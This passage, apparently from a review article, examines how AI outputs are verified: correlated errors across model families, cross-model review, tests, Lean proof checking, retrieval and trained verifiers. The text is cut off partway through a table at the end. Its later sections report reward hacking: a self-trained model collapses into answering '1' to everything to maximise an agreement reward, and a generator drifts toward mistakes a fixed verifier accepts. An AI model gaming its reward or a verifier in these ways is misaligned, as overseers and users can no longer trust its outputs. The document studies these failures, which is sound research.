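The outcome measures also differ. Verifier gain rises if a checker accepts more correct answers or judges a less accurate generator, neither of which affects false agreement. If 60% of claims are true and two checkers together accept 80% of the true ones, reducing false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% would raise precision only from 92.4% to 93.1%. Lu and colleagues could therefore observe larger gains even if shared errors fell no further.

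The two results are compatible if a model is especially likely to accept mistakes like its own, while two models checking a third party's claims mostly fail on the same hard cases. A direct test would compare equally capable verifiers from inside and outside the generator's model family on the same set of the generator's answers. Neither study reports that comparison.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

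*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, which had 71 models and four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

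This agreement matters when a verifier solves the question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If the verifier is also wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong, 60% agreement gives an FPR of 30%. If the two models chose their wrong answers at random, the FPR would be 17%.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree on wrong answers. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than the developer. Their regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, 62% if they are from the same company, and 74% if they are from different companies but both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company and a shared architecture each added about seven percentage points, more than a one-standard-deviation increase in both models' accuracy did.

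Models from different companies can also behave almost identically. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the trend in both studies, because they can make two correct models appear to share a mistake. As models make fewer real mistakes, these errors account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

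Models from different developers also made strongly correlated errors in a more recent study. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder questions, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them. Pairing models from different families therefore lowered the average correlation by at most 0.07.

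Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails on the same problem. Chen gave 67 models 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations on 568 forecasting questions, from 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some forecasting errors come from surprising events that every sensible forecaster would fail to predict, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for questions that already have an answer.

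### A fresh context compared with a different model

A user who wants two reviews could have the generator review its work twice in fresh sessions, or replace one of those reviews with a different model's. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song Tae-Eun, 2026) compared these options on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material. The reviewers were Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

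Having the same model review its work in a fresh session made little difference. Song scored reviews by F1, which runs from 0% to 100% and combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that match planted ones. Claude scored 27.1% in the session where it wrote the material and 28.6% in a fresh one, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, which was not significantly better than Claude's score in a fresh session.

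However, the models found some different errors. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, but they had only 35 in common. Together they found 85.

| Two reviews in fresh sessions | Share of planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 (29 of the 30 pieces) | 52.4% |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews, but not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews. Most of the improvement could therefore come from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing this material. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 pieces for which Song could compare them, the mixed pair led two GPT-5.4 reviews by only 4.1 percentage points. If the two models had detected errors independently, at their own rates, the mixed pair would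 have found about 64% of the errors. It found fewer, so the models missed many of the same ones.

The results by type of material are better evidence that being a different model matters in itself. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with a different model scored 30% to 42%, while all four with Claude scored 17% to 25%. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer overall, did better than Claude on the tutorials. On code, Claude's fresh reviews scored highest, at 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

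Several features of the experiment could distort the comparison. Claude planted the errors, so they may not resemble its accidental mistakes, which it would be most likely to overlook. The program that matched reviews to errors compared keywords with descriptions in Korean. In the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English and most of the other models' reviews were in Korean, so the program may have given Claude too little credit. The Claude records also can't be checked because they lack the model's raw output.

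A different reviewer can also raise false alarms about things it does not know. A keyword search attributed 187 of the 1,995 false positives from GPT-5.4 and Gemini to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool as non-existent. A checker with different training data therefore brings its own errors, some of which lower the TPR.

In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) describe a case where a second model prevented a serious mistake. Their system searched for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes, and 12 attempts produced claimed proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro approved three that GPT-5.4 rejected, so a system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. The researchers did not compare GPT-5.4's review with a second review by Gemini, and they acknowledge they cannot separate the value of a second model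 from that of a second sample.

### A weaker, different checker or a stronger, similar one

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a user can choose between two checkers. The first is a strong model from the generator's family. It accepts 95% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones on a public benchmark, but 35% of this generator's wrong answers. The second is a weaker model from another family, which accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them.

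| Checker | Correct answers accepted, of 600 | Wrong answers accepted, of 400 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, same family, at its benchmark rates | 570 | 60 | 90.5% |
| Strong, same family, on this generator's answers | 570 | 140 | 80.3% |
| Weaker, different family | 480 | 120 | 80.0% |

The strong checker loses almost all of its apparent advantage in precision, but it is still the better choice because it keeps 90 more correct answers. If it accepted more than about 36% of the generator's wrong answers, its precision would fall below the weaker checker's. Once a user has measured both checkers on the generator's own answers, there is no further reason to favor a checker because it comes from a different model family.

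Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested this trade-off on 86 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. Each model produced eight solutions to a problem and then tried to pick a correct one. GPT-5.4-mini had a correct solution among its eight on 54.7% of problems but picked one on only 41.9%. A stronger verifier from another family beat self-selection by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one did 2.3 points worse. These differences amount to about three and two problems, so they are only suggestive.

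A weak checker is at a particular disadvantage when checking a strong generator. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Each judge underestimated the accuracy of models better than itself, because it marked correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. It also overestimated less accurate models, especially those from its own company. *Variation in Verification* found that Qwen2.5-7B was nearly as useful a verifier as GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators, but neither helped much in those cases.

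A better probe of the same model can also expose shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that mass-mean probes on two models had both accepted and tried to identify the false ones. A detector trained to do this using both models' activations had an AUC of 0.82, and one that used only a single model's activations did at least as well. Logistic probes, which were more accurate than the mass-mean probes and were trained only to tell true claims from false ones, reached 0.90 without a third model.

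Using a different model as the checker can still matter when the error has a known cause. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges on questions with cues designed to mislead them, such as an appeal to authority. With the authority cue, Qwen2.5-72B was right 66.5% of the time, and adding an auditor from its own family raised this to 74.0%. An auditor from another family worked better on three of the four kinds of cue, but the best auditor depended on the cue.

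## Checks that bring evidence from outside the model

Models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, so a second model may rate the same false answer as plausible. A calculator, a test, a measurement, a document or a proof checker can contradict that answer even if it sounds plausible. These checks also fail, but for different reasons than a second model does.

Some outside checks, such as consulting a document or taking a measurement, can supply facts that the model's weights do not contain. A calculator or a proof checker only works out what the question already implies. Running code usually does the same, unless the program reads a file or contacts another system.

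| Check | What it adds | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The value of an expression | Slips in arithmetic | A wrong formula |
| Running code | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Crashes and wrong outputs on those inputs | Faults on other inputs, or in behaviour that no test compares |
| Measurement | The state of the thing measured | False claims about that thing | A faulty instrument, or a quantity nobody measured |
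| Retrieved document | A statement from a source | Facts the model lacks or misremembers | Errors in the source, or in the model's choice and reading of it |
| Proof checker | Whether each step of a formal proof follows | Invalid steps and missing cases | A formal statement that differs from what the user meant |

Suppose a car drives to a town at 60 km/h and back at 40 km/h, and a model gives the average speed as 50 km/h. A calculator confirms that (60 + 40)/2 is 50 but doesn't catch the conceptual error. The car spends more time at the lower speed, so the right answer is 48 km/h. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, likewise shows that models with computing tools made far fewer calculation errors but about as many conceptual ones.

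### Tests that pass faulty designs

A test compares a program's behavior with what someone expected, on inputs someone chose. *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) studied what this misses in chip design, using four components of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and the project's own tests. In each test, a simulator runs the design, and a program called a scoreboard compares the design's outputs with those of a reference model.

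The scoreboards do not check some behaviour. One component produces timed pulses, and its scoreboard discards any pulse with an unexpected period before making the comparison. The test therefore passes even when a bug changes the period.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to insert 564 one-line bugs, and 241 of the altered designs passed every test. From these, the researchers removed duplicates, changes that had no effect on the outputs, changes the tests never triggered, and a few that their tools could not handle. That left 68 candidate escapes, which changed the design's behaviour during the tests without making any test fail.

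A changed design is faulty only if it violates its specification. To find violations, Claude Opus 5.5 read the component's documentation and a recording of its internal signals at every clock cycle, but not its code. It listed behaviour that seemed to contradict the documentation. A second copy of the model, which also saw an excerpt of the code, turned the findings into precise rules. A formal verification tool then searched for any sequence of inputs that would break each rule. A rule counted as a detection only if the altered design could break it and the tool proved that the original design never could.

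This procedure confirmed 41 of the 68 candidates as real escapes. The other 27 may include changes that violate no documented requirement, so the procedure may have found more than 60% of the real escapes.

The recordings gave the model evidence that was in neither its weights nor the documentation. When the model wrote rules from the documentation and a list of signal names, it detected only 11 of the 68. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the recordings, because this version also lacked the code excerpt and ran once per component rather than once per altered design.

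The documentation was also sometimes wrong. Of the 167 rules that reached the verification tool, 86 failed on the original design, and many of these correctly expressed a documented requirement that the design does not follow. For example, according to the documentation for the pattern generator, disabling a channel is equivalent to resetting it, but a channel disabled before it finishes its pattern stays active. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues could filter out these false alarms because they had the designs from before the bugs were introduced. An engineer on a real project has no such copy and would have to decide in each case whether the rule or the design was wrong.

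### How a proof checker works

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, which tests can't do for most programs because there are too many inputs. There are about 10²⁴ different ten-byte files alone. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any file smaller than 1,024³ bytes returns the original. The theorem doesn't establish that the new version makes files smaller, since a pair of programs that copied the file without compressing it would also satisfy it.

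The website of Lean has a short example of a checked proof. The theorem is that for every whole number x and every n from 0 upwards,

(x − 1)(1 + x + x² + … + xⁿ⁻¹) = xⁿ − 1

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's language, where every symbol has an exact definition.
2. A person or a model writes a proof. This one starts with n = 0, where both sides are 0. It then shows that if the equation holds for one value of n, it holds for the next, because the extra term adds (x − 1)xⁿ to the left side, and xⁿ − 1 + (x − 1)xⁿ equals xⁿ⁺¹ − 1.
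3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

The kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive it is. For a fixed statement, its false positive rate (FPR) is practically zero, so a model can submit thousands of attempts without accumulating the false acceptances that limit resampling with weaker verifiers. A rejection is much less informative, because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap, even if the theorem is true. The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July, Lean (2026) fixed one that could have let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. A separately written checker did not have this bug.

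OpenAI followed the same steps on a much larger scale for its result of 24 November 2026 on the Fourier transform, which converts N samples of a signal into the strengths of its frequencies. The standard method since 1965 takes about N log N operations. OpenAI proved that the minimum in the usual theoretical model is about N√(log N).

*The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the formal statement, which is short enough to read. Each gate multiplies two earlier values by any weights and adds the results. The complexity of a transform is the smallest number of gates that computes it exactly. The theorems state that every circuit for the transform needs at least a constant times N√(log N) gates, and that N(log N)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough for any ε > 0.

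OpenAI proved the lower bound by showing how to turn any circuit into a matrix made of two simple parts, which is impossible if the circuit has too few gates. It proved the upper bound by constructing a circuit that predicts almost all of the outputs with a polynomial and corrects the rest.

A blogger who writes as Ikesan repeated the mechanical check on an Apple computer, where the proof took about four hours to build. The proof had no unfinished parts and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The check also rejected a statement deliberately altered to have an exponent of 1/3, which confirms that the proof supports the original statement and not just a similar one.

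### What the checker does not certify

A Lean certificate establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) warns that the certificate does not establish that the statement means what the reader thinks it means.

The Fourier theorem is only about the number of gates. The speed of audio software also depends on memory access and the work of preparing the weights, which a gate count does not include. Maier estimates that, before accounting for these, a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of four to five on a million samples. OpenAI's paper also includes a result about multiplying polynomials that is not in the Lean version.

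A mistranslated statement can be harder to notice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

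People would notice that mistake because it made the theorem false, but they could miss one that makes a theorem easier to prove. If the translation covered only n = 3, the statement would be true, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena later counted 290 results with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so a reader who assumed it did would be relying on a claim OpenAI hadn't made.

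Reading the statement is not always practical. The company Axiom produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena argues that the best evidence for those definitions is that the proof succeeded. This is reasonable because many mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable. However, a successful proof gives little protection against mistakes that made the theorem easier to prove.

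The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a difference in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof establishes its own formal statement, but it does not verify steps in the written proof that differ from its own.

### Writing a specification in two languages

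The same gap affects software. A specification is a formula that determines which outputs are acceptable for each input, and a model often writes it by translating the user's request. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to catch bad translations without asking a person to read them.

One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Counting from 0, the answer for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] is 1. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for this task. Five were correct, but eight shared a mistake that allowed −1 for every list. Choosing the most common version would select one with this mistake, which would accept a buggy program that returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3].

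Dai and colleagues instead had the model write the specification in two invented languages. An algorithm builds each language's vocabulary by cutting ten of the model's first attempts into fragments, with the cuts in different places for each language. The model therefore cannot copy the structure of one specification when it writes the other. It writes ten specifications in each language, and a program called a solver looks for pairs, one from each language, that it can prove equivalent. The method accepts only specifications with such a match.

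The solver checks from outside the model whether two specifications agree. The evidence about what the user wanted still comes from one model, so the method depends on the model making different mistakes in the two languages. The model did so to a limited extent. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share with exactly the same meaning fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on the harder LiveCodeBench.

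The effect on what a user would accept was larger. The table gives rough outcomes per 100 tasks, calculated by multiplying the average share of tasks with an accepted specification by the average share of those specifications that were correct. A specification counted as correct only if it accepted every correct output in the tests and caught every buggy program.

| Tasks | Method | Accepted | Correct | Wrong |
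|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Most common version | 73 | 24 | 49 |
| HumanEval+ | Match between two languages | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| LiveCodeBench | Most common version | 49 | 10 | 39 |
| LiveCodeBench | Match between two languages | 9 | 4 | 5 |

Requiring a match removes most of the wrong specifications, but it also removes many correct ones, and about half of the specifications it accepts are still wrong. In most of the false acceptances that Dai and colleagues examined, none of the model's first attempts had been right, so the versions in both languages were built from wrong attempts.

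Disagreement between the languages can be useful. Another task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside a different word, but the description does not say what to do if the second word is empty. In one language, all ten specifications required the answer "true" for this case. In the other, eight of ten required "false". No solver can determine which answer the user meant, but the disagreement shows that the user should be asked about this case.

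### When the reference answer is wrong

Benchmarks often check an answer against an expert's. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this for 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically each take a world expert about a day or less. They converted the answers to numbers that would be hard to guess, so that a mismatch would be easy to detect.

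OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and computing tools, got 49 of the 50 right. Several more of its answers were initially marked wrong, but when the researchers and the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

When a generator is this accurate, a mismatch with the reference answer is poor evidence that the generator is wrong. Suppose the generator is wrong on 2% of problems and the reference is wrong on 4%, independently. The reference alone is then wrong on 3.9% of problems and the generator alone on 1.9%, so a mismatch is about twice as likely to come from an error in the reference.

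*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Reviewers examined 98 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam on which the grading had rejected a model's answer. They attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. The model was not necessarily right in those 86 cases, because a benchmark error can be a faulty question as well as a faulty reference answer.

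If reviews of this kind cover only rejected answers, they can raise a model's score but not lower it. When the model and the reference make the same mistake, their answers match, so the model's answer is accepted and nobody reviews it.

### Retrieved documents

A document can settle questions that no calculation can, such as the date of Adam Kalai's birthday. But it can also support a false answer if its author was mistaken or it is out of date, like the draft report in the VeriHarness example. Several documents that repeat the same mistaken report add little evidence beyond the first.

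Retrieval also depends heavily on the model, which usually writes the search query, chooses among the results and interprets the text. If the model misreads the question, it may search for the wrong thing and find good evidence that answers a different question.

Chandra and colleagues ran five AI agents on their physics problems with and without web search. The agents were solving problems rather than checking answers, but a verifier would be prone to some of the same errors. One problem concerned a black hole in four dimensions, while the closest published paper covered five dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the paper's formulas without adapting them. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a relevant paper, although the question specified different data. It did not make that mistake without web search.

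Neither error came from the paper. A verifier that only checked whether the formula or the data appeared in a published source would have accepted both answers. To reject them, it would have had to compare the source's assumptions with those in the question, which is a judgement the model can get wrong again.

Web search made little difference to the scores overall. Astra solved 49 problems with it and 46 without, Opus solved 46 both times, and GLM solved 21 with it and 26 without. Each agent attempted each version only once, so these differences could be due to chance. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. If so, looking up a paper the model was trained on is a weak check, because any error in the paper may already be in the weights. Retrieval can add more when the model could not have learned the contents, as with a private record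 or a result published after its training.

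## Where a trained verifier's information comes from

A trained verifier learns from earlier answers that a person or a program marked right or wrong, and applies what it learned to a new, unmarked answer. It usually lacks the evidence about that answer that a test or a document would provide.

### Learning from marked answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, established the approach that later work followed, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They had people write 8,500 school maths problems with solutions, named the collection GSM8K, and set aside about 1,000 of the problems for testing. The method has four steps.

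1. Fine-tune a model on the written solutions to the other 7,500 problems. This model is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each of those problems from the generator, and mark a solution correct if its final answer matches the known one.
3. Train a second model to predict the mark from the problem and the solution. Its output is the probability that the solution is correct.
4. For each test problem, sample 100 new solutions and return the one with the highest probability.

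A generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, its system scored 55% on problems from the collection, and a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

Majority voting over 100 sampled solutions can help even without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues combined the two methods by letting only the verifier's highest-ranked solutions vote. With 100 samples, the top three to five solutions gave the best result. If the verifier's scores had added nothing to the agreement among samples, a larger vote should have done at least as well.

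The verifier can start as a copy of the generator. Cobbe and colleagues tried both this and starting from the original GPT-3 model, and the copy did slightly better. Before it is trained as a verifier, the copy contains no information that the generator lacks. Its training data consist of problems the generator was already trained on, the generator's own solutions and the marks, so only the marks are new. The probes described earlier are also trained on marks, but their training leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

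In one test problem, a kennel has three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kg of food a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3 kg, and the task is to find how much food they need in a week. The fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter model answered 49 kg because it counted only one German Shepherd and got the bulldogs' share wrong. When the verifier chose among 100 samples, the system returned the right answer, 147 kg. Fine-tuning had shown the generator only correct solutions, whereas the marks used to train the verifier also identify the generator's typical mistakes, which might include leaving one of the given numbers unused.

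A program computed the 750,000 marks from the solutions and 7,500 known answers, so by the data-processing inequality the marks carry no more outside information than those answers. They also contain no information about a new problem, so the verifier has to rely on signs of error that carry over from old ones. Learning these takes a large enough training set. With few training problems the verifier brought no benefit, probably because it memorised the answers.

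Cobbe and colleagues suggest that verifiers often rely on coarse features of a solution instead of checking its reasoning, because a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The training labels are also imperfect, since a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as correct. Accuracy rose as the researchers sampled up to 400 solutions per problem, then fell as they sampled more, which they attribute to the verifier overrating some wrong solutions.

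### A verifier that learns from the reference solution

A mark can show that a solution is wrong, but not where the error is. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) therefore trains a verifier with full reference solutions. Wu and Raghunathan observe that a model can often find a flaw by comparing a solution with a correct one, even if it can't find the flaw unaided.

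Suppose a verifier is trained on a model's answer to a problem that asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. The model adds the 25 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6 and answers 41. It has counted the eight multiples of 12 twice, so the right answer is 33.

1. A copy of the model, called the student, reads the problem and the faulty solution. It writes a verdict and an explanation, and may well accept the solution.
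2. Another copy, the teacher, has the same text in its context plus the reference solution. For each token the student writes, the training program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the possible next tokens. The teacher, with the answer 33 in view, gives more probability to a rejection and to words about double counting.
3. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, a technique called distillation. It also rewards verdicts that agree with the known answer.
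4. After training, the student judges new solutions without a reference.

In the tests, the student checked solutions by Qwen3-8B, the model it was copied from. It either accepted a solution or explained what was wrong, in which case Qwen3-8B revised its work, for up to 20 rounds. The "hard" problems were those Qwen3-8B solved at least once, but in fewer than 20% of its attempts, and the "hardest" were those it never solved in 32 attempts.

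| Problems | Untrained verifier | Trained student | Qwen3-32B without a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths | 20.6% | 27.4% | 17.8% |
| Hard science | 11.4% | 42.4% | 25.1% |
| Hardest science | 2.1% | 21.0% | 8.9% |

On the hardest maths problems, accuracy with the student reached 5.5%, up to twice that with the untrained verifier. The abstract's claim that the method "roughly doubles accuracy on hard math" fits the hardest problems, but accuracy on the hard problems improved by about a third. The comparison with Qwen3-32B also favours the smaller model, because it could revise its work many times.

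The student has no reference solutions to the test problems, but it has learned from other problems to predict what a reader with the solution would object to. In the counting example, it might learn to flag possible double counting whenever a solution adds two overlapping groups. The original model may well have encoded that rule without applying it when it checked. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the student gets more usable information from the same problem and solution.

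Distillation can't supply missing facts about new questions in this way. If a reference solution gave Adam Kalai's birthday, the student could memorise the date, but it would be no better at checking anyone else's birthday. Some of the improvement in science could still come from memorised facts that both training and test problems depend on.

Training on right-or-wrong verdicts alone helped only marginally in maths, so the content of the reference solutions mattered. To isolate the effect of the explanations, Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the true one. On hard maths, the untrained model's explanations then raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points compared with a message saying only that the solution seemed incorrect. The student's explanations added another 3.2 points. The student's own verdicts were also three to five times as precise as the untrained model's when both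 accepted the same share of solutions.

A student half the size of the generator did nearly as well, reaching 26.4% on hard maths. A student with 1.7 billion parameters reached 21.7%, about the same as the untrained 8-billion-parameter verifier.

### Learning to verify and learning to solve

An answer key can train a model to solve problems or to judge solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. One copy of each model earned rewards for correct solutions, and another only for correct verdicts on its own solutions, half of which were correct.

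The table gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems, and the accuracy of verdicts on another model's solutions.

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify | Verdicts, before training | Verdicts, trained to solve | Verdicts, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
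| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models only to verify solutions made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve problems directly. The verification-trained models also wrote shorter solutions, averaging 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458 for the 7B model. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models notice their errors while they work. To support this, the researchers planted mistakes in partly finished solutions and found that the verification-trained model recovered more often.

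Chen and colleagues' conclusion that learning to solve does not improve verification holds only for the two smaller models. The largest gained 4.4 percentage points in verification from training to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 it gained from training to verify. The models were judging a DeepSeek model's solutions, so these results don't measure self-verification directly. When the 1.5B model judged its own solutions, training to solve did not improve its verdicts.

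Both kinds of training used the same answer key. Rewards for solving problems don't require a model to judge whether an answer is correct, so it can earn them without learning to do so. An answer key therefore makes the information available, but the reward affects how much of it the model learns to use when judging answers.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the smallest model's verdicts could improve the accuracy of a majority vote over 32 samples. When the model had been trained to solve problems, adding its verdicts changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.2 percentage points on four sets of problems. When it had been trained to verify, the changes ranged from 0 to +3.4 points. The largest gain, on a set of 30 problems, amounts to one more correct answer.

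Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, trained one network to both solve problems and verify its solutions. As the model improves, most of its solutions become correct, so if every accurate verdict earned the same reward, it could score well by accepting everything. They therefore scaled the reward by difficulty. If six of eight solutions to a problem are right, accepting a right one earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. A model that always accepts then earns an average of 0.375, the same as one that always rejects, while perfect verdicts earn 0.75.

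The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 418 of the 500 problems in MATH500. Its verdicts on its own solutions were 87.2% accurate, compared with 73.2% for the original model's verdicts. But accepting every solution would have been 83.6% accurate. The reported accuracy and F1 score imply that the trained model accepted 414 of the 418 correct solutions and 60 of the 82 wrong ones, an FPR of 73%. Its precision was 87.3%, a verifier gain of 3.7 percentage points. The same calculation for GPT-4o, judging the same solutions, gives a precision of 87.4%.

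Zhang and colleagues then used the verdicts as extra weight in a vote over 16 samples. This raised accuracy on MATH500 from 86.0% with a plain majority vote to 87.2%. For a smaller model that reasons at length, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 93.6%, but only with a well-chosen weight. The improvement disappeared when the verdicts counted ten times as much. The researchers compared weights on the same 500 problems, so the 2.6-point gain may be somewhat overstated. On the 2025 AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 19.0% with its verdicts and 21.7% without them.

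Other methods combine solving and verifying more closely. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes training one network on both correct solutions and marked solutions with a single objective. In *FABSVer* (2026), the model writes its solution and its verdict in one pass. This saves computation but loses the advantage of checking the solution in a fresh context.

### Training on the model's own majority answer

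Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The training program treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every solution that reached it.

Training a model on the most common answer among its samples can move its accuracy on that problem towards 100% if the answer is right, using information that was already in the samples. If the answer is wrong, the model stops producing the right one.

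At its peak, the method roughly doubled the original model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems outside the training data. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training with the true answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy achieved by training with the true answers.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with incoherent text followed by "1". The reward depends only on agreement, so a model that gives the same answer to everything gets the maximum reward. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO.

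Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. One was to stop training at the right moment. They could identify that moment using true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems (about 170), but not using the model's own reward, which rose as accuracy fell. Another way was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could select by how strongly the samples agreed. This prevented a collapse for as long as they trained.

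They also took the majority answers once, from the original model, and kept them fixed. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. Some of the fixed answers were wrong, but the answers differed from problem to problem, so answering "1" every time no longer earned the full reward.

### When a generator trains against a fixed verifier

A fixed verifier that scores whole solutions also makes errors, and training can make the generator produce more of the mistakes that the verifier accepts. The verifier's old error rates then no longer apply, even though it still scores each answer the same way.

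In the earlier invented case of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct and 400 are wrong, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones. If the wrong answers consist of 300 obvious mistakes and 100 plausible ones, and the verifier accepts 10% of the obvious mistakes and 90% of the plausible ones, its FPR is still 30%. In each round of training, the generator learns to reproduce the accepted answers in exactly the proportions in which they occur.

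| Rounds of training | Generator's accuracy | FPR | Precision predicted from the old rates | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 70% | 93.1% | 85.3% |
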